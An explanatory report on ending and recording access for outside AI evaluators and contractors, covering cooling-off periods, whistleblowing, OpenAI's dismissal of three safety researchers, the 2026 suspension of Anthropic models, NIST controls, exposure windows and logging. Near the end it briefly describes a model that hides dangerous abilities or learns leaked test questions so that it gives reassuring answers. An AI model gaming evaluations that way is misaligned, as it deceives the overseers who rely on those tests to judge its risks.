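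Developers can enforce confidentiality agreements, although it is difficult to prove that a former evaluator has used something they remember. A developer and METR could also agree that METR will not assign a person to a rival's assessment for some months. That agreement would probably be easier to defend in court, because it restricts METR's staffing and leaves the person free to take another job. Legislators could impose a cooling-off period by statute, as they did for bank examiners.

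Even an enforceable bar would make evaluators harder to recruit, because few people have the expertise and AI developers are the obvious next employers for many of them. Charnock and colleagues accept that cooling-off periods restrict careers, and consider it impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to a leading developer. They give more weight to disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

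METR could make a bar more acceptable by paying people while it lasts, but this would be expensive. If someone worked for two years and then received full pay for a one-year bar, METR would spend 50% more on that person's salary.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators so they do not become too friendly with the staff they assess. Rotation makes evaluators more independent but exposes secrets to more people. If METR replaced all six people at Anthropic every year, 18 people would have had employee-like access after three years, rather than six.

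### Whistleblowing

If an evaluator finds a serious problem that the developer refuses to fix, Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator take it first to a senior employee responsible for safety and then to the board or another oversight body. They want government to become a further step as embedded assessments mature.

Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to be able to report serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. The contract would preserve evaluators' existing legal whistleblowing rights and make an exception to its confidentiality rules. They admit that this could expose developers to more legal risk, and that it may be difficult to define which information the exception covers.

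Some of the controls described above would make whistleblowing harder. An evaluator who cannot take notes away, and whose account closes within an hour of a dispute, may have only memory to support a complaint. Holding the notes in escrow could help if the evaluator could have them released to a regulator without the developer's consent. The developer should also preserve its logs when it revokes someone's access, so that an investigator could later check whether it did so because of a security problem or because the person asked an unwelcome question.

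### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Employees can also get into trouble for what they tell evaluators. On 1 October OpenAI told AFP that it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Citing the Wall Street Journal, AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety or alignment and had recently posted publicly about AI's dangers.

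*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Journal's original report, in which unnamed sources said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Journal did not say the dismissals were connected to the Hugging Face investigation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

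Two of the researchers drew a connection to evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during that investigation. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further details.

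Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three researchers wrote in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

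OpenAI responded publicly on 9 October. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that an investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

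Much of what OpenAI and the researchers say is compatible. OpenAI could have fired Korbak over his communication with METR and also believed that this communication broke its rules. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers shared anything they were not allowed to, and whether that was the real reason for firing them. OpenAI did not identify the information, so outsiders cannot judge. The researchers' accounts of their dismissals are first-hand, but the researchers may not know everything the investigation found.

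If OpenAI is right, the leak came from permanent employees with valid access, and an outside evaluator at most received it. OpenAI could not have prevented the leak by closing METR's accounts sooner.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees reluctant to talk to evaluators. Charnock and colleagues had warned that staff might censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels hidden from them. Appointing a contact person is not enough to solve this problem, since Korbak was one. A developer can reduce it by writing down what its employees may share with each evaluator and whom they should ask when unsure.

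### Where OpenAI's programme stands

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company to giving outside evaluators more access. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, KJZZ reported. OpenAI, however, said in its 9 October note that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

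OpenAI has shown at least one sign of cooperation with METR since then. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists a 22 October post about a three-week exercise, similar to METR's first visit to Anthropic, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee tested how OpenAI monitors its agents for misaligned behaviour. The exercise may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is only weak evidence that they did not harm the relationship, but OpenAI had evidently not stopped METR from publishing the results.

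## How access is ended and recorded

Ending a temporary holder's access takes several steps, and usually no single person knows about all of them. A supplier knows that a contractor has left, an IT department controls the login, and a project manager may be the only one who remembers an API key. Security standards describe most of the steps but usually let each organisation decide how quickly to take them.

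### The steps in order

Offboarding starts with notice that the engagement is ending, usually from the supplier or the home employer, so late notice delays every later step. If a supplier sends its list of leavers every Friday, someone who leaves on Monday can keep their access until Friday, even if the developer closes accounts within minutes of receiving the list.

An administrator then disables the central login that gives the person access to most of the organisation's systems. According to guidance on Open Security Architecture, a site that republishes security standards, organisations sometimes consider disabling a worker's accounts before telling them they have been dismissed. Opexus cut off access for only one of the two brothers it fired, and the other deleted its customers' databases within about an hour.

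Next, the administrator ends any open sessions by cancelling the tokens that keep the person logged in. Otherwise, a chatbot open in a browser tab may keep working after the login is disabled. Many services let an administrator log a user out of every device at once.

The administrator also revokes the person's API keys and disconnects linked applications. These are programs that the person has allowed to use their account, such as a note-taking tool that sends meeting transcripts to a chatbot. Each one holds its own token, which may still work after a password change. If the person had access to a key shared by the whole team, the team needs a new one.

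Somebody then has to decide what happens to the person's AI agents and scheduled jobs, such as a script that tests a model every night. If the host still needs the script, a current worker should take it over and give it a new key before the administrator revokes the old one. It is better to do this before the person's last day, while they can still explain the script.

The organisation also collects laptops, security keys and identity cards. Finally, someone searches the logs for activity after the engagement ended and tries each revoked credential to confirm that it no longer works.

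The administrator disables the login before ending sessions and revoking keys, because a person who could still log in could start a new session or create another key.

### Why other credentials outlast the login

Many organisations use single sign-on, in which one login opens many services. When a contractor opens a chatbot this way, the chatbot sends them to the employer's login service, which checks their identity and sends back the result. The chatbot then starts its own session and may not check with the login service again until that session expires. If sessions last 12 hours and the administrator disables the login two hours after a session starts, the contractor may keep access for another ten hours.

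An API key keeps working after the employer disables a login because the developer's server checks the key against its own list of valid keys, which stays the same. Tools with separate passwords have the same problem.

Some services let the employer's login service automatically close an account when someone leaves. An administrator still needs to check whether closing the account also ends its sessions and revokes its keys, because services differ. Okta, which sells central login services, warns that a company may deactivate a leaver's account but overlook service accounts, which are accounts that programs use.

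### Calculating the exposure window

If an engagement ends at time *E* and the person's credentials stop working at times *S₁*, *S₂* and so on up to *Sₙ*, the exposure window is the latest of those times minus *E*:

exposure window = max(*S₁*, *S₂*, …, *Sₙ*) − *E*

Suppose a contractor's engagement ends at 5 p.m. on a Friday. An administrator disables the login five minutes later, but the contractor's session token stays valid for another 60 minutes. The contractor also has an API key, which nobody remembers until someone finds it in a review 62 days after the engagement ended.

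| Credential | Time from end of engagement until it stops working |
|---|---|
| Central login | 5 minutes |
| Session token | 65 minutes |
| API key | 62 days |

The exposure window is 62 days, because the key is the last credential to stop working. Disabling the login in one minute instead of five would not have shortened it. If the key had expired seven days after the engagement ended, the window would have been seven days. If it had expired at 5 p.m. on the last day, the window would have been 65 minutes, and ending the session along with the login would have cut that to five minutes.

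An organisation can automate the replacement of keys that expire every week, but the program that issues new keys has to check that the person still works there. Otherwise it will send a former contractor a new key every week.

A calculated window covers only the credentials that someone has found. If the contractor had another key that the review missed, the true window would be longer than 62 days and still growing. The window also doesn't measure what each credential can do. Two months of access to a public chatbot may matter less than five minutes of access to model weights, because five minutes could be enough to start copying them.

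### Delegated access

AI developers often use delegated access, in which they approve an organisation and the organisation decides which of its workers may use the model. This is practical because a bank, for example, knows its own analysts far better than a developer does. But the bank also decides when an analyst's access ends, and the developer may never learn that the analyst has left.

More organisations may stand between the developer and the person using the model. Suppose a hospital has access to a restricted model and hires an IT company, whose contractor uses the hospital's account. When the contractor quits, the IT company knows that day, but the hospital finds out only when the IT company tells it. The developer still sees requests arriving with the hospital's credential.

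A developer can reduce its dependence on the customer by requiring an individual identifier with every request. An identifier such as "user 4127" is enough to compare with the customer's list of current users, so a name isn't necessary. The developer could also accept only 24-hour passes issued by the customer's login service to current users. Once the customer removes someone, that person's access would end within a day.

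Neither measure helps if the customer hasn't noticed the departure. Customers can check their user lists against their payroll, but contractors and seconded staff often aren't on it, so customers also need a list of temporary engagements with their end dates.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order showed how hard it can be to withdraw a model from some people but not others. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work.

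Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

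The order's legal terms differed slightly from Anthropic's summary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models, or giving any foreign person access to them. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement would stand until the Commerce Department revised or withdrew it. Anthropic could apply for licences, but the requirement was in effect a ban until it received one.

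The letter also covered fewer people than the term "foreign national" suggests. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations' definition excludes lawful residents of the United States. A French engineer living permanently in California would probably have been allowed to use the models, but a check that accepted only US passports would have blocked the engineer. Anthropic therefore needed to know each user's immigration status as well as their citizenship.

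Anthropic had already added a rule on identity checks to its privacy policy that month. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, users might "in certain circumstances" have to upload a government document such as a driving licence or passport. A driving licence can help confirm someone's age and identity, but it usually doesn't show whether they are a US citizen or resident.

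### What revocation by person would have required

To keep the models open to permitted users, Anthropic would have needed much more than a list of nationalities:

- Each request would have to carry the identity of one person, even if it came from a company's own software.
- Anthropic's server would have to check that person's status before answering.
- Cloud companies that host or resell the models would have to make the same check.
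- Customers would have to find every internal tool and agent that used the models on someone's behalf.

In *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester considered checks harder at resellers and customers than at Anthropic. An employer can control its own workers' access fairly easily, but a developer has little direct knowledge of its customers' staff. Forrester also expected that legal, privacy and personnel departments would have to agree on what nationality data a company could collect and who could see it.

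Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a foreign contractor with no Anthropic account may still use Fable 5 through an internal tool that sends requests to it. Some tools also switch automatically to a developer's newest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without anyone deciding to. The law firm advised customers to check model names, automatic routing and fallback settings, and to keep records of when access stopped.

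Ordinary offboarding is easier in one respect, because the organisation already knows whose access should end and does not have to establish anyone's nationality. But an administrator removing a departed contractor's access still has to find the internal tools the contractor can reach.

The suspension also differed from revocation because it disabled models rather than accounts. A developer that shuts down a model in an emergency therefore still has to offboard the people who have left. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a former contractor's forgotten key could still have worked for those. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the same key could have worked for it again unless someone had revoked it.

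### Approval by organisation

The government eased the order on 26 June by approving some US companies to use Mythos 5 again, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. More than 100 companies and institutions were due to get access, according to a Reuters report cited in Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5*.

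*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the new letter, which removed the licence requirement for listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign national employees. This is delegated access, since each organisation would decide which of its employees could use the model.

The quoted passage does not mention contractors or seconded staff. A foreign engineer on loan to an approved company might count as an employee of the home employer only, and so fall outside the exemption. The approved companies presumably had to decide for themselves whether such people were covered, and the cautious choice was to deny them access to the model. The uncertainty was brief, because the government lifted all the controls on 30 June.

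Reports also differ on what prompted the order. Anthropic attributed it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mint relayed a further claim that US officials had learned that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, and that they believed the company had ties to China. If that is right, the officials were worried about a customer Anthropic had approved, and closing former workers' accounts would not have addressed their concern.

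### Whether access counts as an export

Lawyers questioned whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown noted that the department had treated remote use of a model as a "release" of controlled technology. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

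According to Harvard Law Review, the department could reply that access to Fable amounts to handing over the technology, because someone with enough access could train a rival model on its answers. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled person could slowly work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model through its answers would not make every answer an export.

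Reddie said the underlying difficulty is the difference between having access to a capability and possessing the technology. That difference also explains why Anthropic could shut off its models within hours, while Meta could not do the same with Llama.

### What NIST requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must follow and many companies use voluntarily. Four of its controls cover most of offboarding. NIST leaves many of the deadlines blank for each organisation to fill in.

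| Control | What the organisation has to do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Tell account managers when someone leaves, transfers or no longer needs access; review accounts; change shared passwords when someone leaves the group | How soon to tell them; how often to review |
| PS-4, termination | Disable access, revoke credentials, hold an exit interview, recover equipment, and keep control of the person's files and systems | How soon to disable access |
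| PS-5, transfer | Change permissions to suit the new role and notify the people responsible | How soon to act and notify |
| PS-7, external personnel | Require suppliers to report when workers who hold credentials leave or transfer | How soon suppliers must report |

An organisation could therefore comply with a deadline of an hour or a month, as long as it chose the deadline and kept to it. This flexibility is reasonable for a catalogue that covers everything from payroll systems to weapons, but a customer told that a developer "follows NIST" still has to ask which deadlines the developer chose.

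Some US government programmes set specific deadlines. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, allows four hours to disable a departing worker's access at its lowest security level, according to Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination (L)(M)(H)*. myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination* gives one hour for Defense Department cloud systems. Both deadlines appear in the clause on disabling system access. The next clause, on revoking credentials, has no deadline, so an organisation could read the rule as covering only the login and leave the API keys for later. It is safer to treat access as continuing until every credential has stopped working.

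PS-4 applies when employment ends, so it suits a dismissed employee better than a seconded one, who returns to a job at the home employer. PS-5 may not fit either, because the guidance in *PS-5 Personnel Transfer* limits it to moves that are permanent or long enough to justify the effort. For a three-month secondment, the host can rely on AC-2, which applies whenever someone no longer needs an account.

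PS-7 fits contractors most closely because it makes the supplier responsible for reporting departures. It also requires the organisation to monitor whether suppliers comply. A developer could check this each week by comparing its active accounts with the supplier's list of current workers.

For systems that need more protection, NIST also has provisions for closing temporary accounts automatically after a set period, rather than "at the convenience of the system administrator", and for disabling accounts that nobody has used for a set time. The automatic end date is more useful for temporary access holders, because an inactivity rule would miss a forgotten key that a script uses every night.

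NIST also describes systems that withdraw permissions immediately, without waiting for the user to log out and start a new session. In the illustrative example, this would have ended access when the login closed, instead of 60 minutes later when the session token expired.

### The EU code and OWASP's list

The security measures in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice focus on protecting unreleased model weights from both insiders and outside attackers. Signatories are to give access only to the people and software that need it, and to audit those permissions at least every six months. They are also to run background checks on employees and contractors who could access the weights.

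An audit every six months is useful for catching permissions that offboarding missed, but it is a poor substitute for removing them promptly. Someone who left the day after an audit could keep their permission for almost six months if nobody removed it.

The Code will also add to the number of outsiders whose access has to end. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They also cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which would give developers more people to offboard each year.

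OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, puts improper offboarding first on its 2025 list of the ten main risks from non-human identities, which are the accounts and keys that programs use. Kratikal, a security company, describes improper offboarding as failing to remove service accounts and access keys when they are no longer needed, for example after an organisation retires the application that used them.

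If the host still uses a tool that runs on a departing contractor's key, the host has to replace the key. *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial Japanese translation, also lists long-lived secrets and the reuse of one identity for several purposes. Both make replacement harder. For example, if five programs share a key, the host can't safely revoke it until someone has updated all five.

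GitGuardian writes that identities belonging to programs can outnumber those belonging to people by 100 to 1 in a modern company. It sells tools for managing program identities, so it has a reason to favor a high estimate. Even at 10 to 1, a company with 5,000 workers would have 50,000 such identities, too many for an administrator to remember. Each one needs a recorded owner and purpose, so that searching for a departing person's name finds the keys they were responsible for.

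### How many leaked keys still work

In 2023, GitGuardian and the researcher Tom Forbes searched public Python software and found 3,938 different passwords, keys and other secrets, of which 768, or about 20%, still worked. NHI Mgmt Group, a firm that specialises in credentials used by programs, cites these figures.

The study measured how many secrets worked when tested, not how long they had been public, so a working key might have leaked the previous day or several years earlier. The figures are also three years old and cover many kinds of secret, so they are a weak guide to AI keys today. One AI key, xAI's first to be exposed, kept working for at least 59 days after GitGuardian warned the employee.

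NHI Mgmt Group notes that replacing or withdrawing published software that contains a secret does not remove the secret, because people can still get the earlier copy.

A departed contractor's key may keep working longer than a leaked one. No security company will come across a key that exists only on a contractor's home computer, so the organisation has to find it in its own records.

### What logs can prove

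A log normally records when a request arrived, which credential it used, which model it was for and whether the server allowed it. It may also record the internet address the request came from and the full text of the prompt and answer.

Suppose a log shows that a former contractor's key made 400 successful requests at 2 a.m., eight days after the contract ended. This proves that the key still worked and that somebody or something used it, but not that the contractor did. A script could have sent the requests, or a thief could have copied the key. Evidence that the contractor had logged in minutes earlier with a physical security key would make a much stronger case that the contractor was responsible.

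Refused requests also help establish when access ended. If the server rejects the key at 9:00 on Monday, access through that key had ended by then. An administrator can create this evidence by testing the key immediately after revoking it. The time of the refusal is then a reliable end point for calculating the exposure window.

An empty log is good evidence that nobody used a credential only if the log covers the whole period and every way the credential could be used. In the illustrative example, the review found the key after 62 days. If the developer kept prompts and answers for only 30 days, it could no longer read anything from the first 32 days. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. A developer could keep the record of times and credentials for longer than the prompts, because that record takes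 less space and reveals less about users.

Logs may also be incomplete or altered if someone under investigation could edit them. It helps to send a second copy to a system that ordinary administrators can't change.

Logs are much less useful when people share an account. If five contractors use the same login and one leaves, a request the next week could have come from any of the five. NIST tells organisations to consider this loss of accountability before allowing shared accounts. Changing the password when someone leaves doesn't show who used the account before the change.

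IP addresses and working hours may help an investigator narrow down who used a shared account. But contractors often work from home at irregular times, and a VPN can hide their location. Giving each person a separate account takes more work to administer but avoids most of this guesswork.

### How logging can expose an evaluator's tests

Logging is a particular problem for outside evaluators because the developer running the model receives every prompt they send. If the developer stores these prompts, its staff can study the tests, much as they could by reading an on-site evaluator's notes.

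Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret questions to test whether a model hides dangerous abilities. If the questions get into the next model's training data, even by accident, that model may give reassuring answers because it has learned the test. The evaluator would have to write new questions, but might not know that the old ones had leaked.

The simplest protection is for the developer not to store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. The developer would still record the time, credential and model for each request, which is enough to detect use of the key after the evaluation has ended. But if the key were stolen, or an employee of the evaluator used it for a cyberattack, the developer would have no text to examine. Even the basic record reveals something about the evaluator's work, since a sudden burst of requests to one model suggests that the evaluator has found something interesting.

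Another approach is to encrypt the stored text and require both the developer and the evaluator to agree before anyone reads it. An evaluator could then block an investigation into its own misconduct by refusing, so if there is evidence of misuse, the contract should let a neutral third party decide whether the text can be read. The contract should also bar the developer from training on the prompts, name the few security staff who may see them in an emergency, and require the developer to tell the evaluator whenever someone does.
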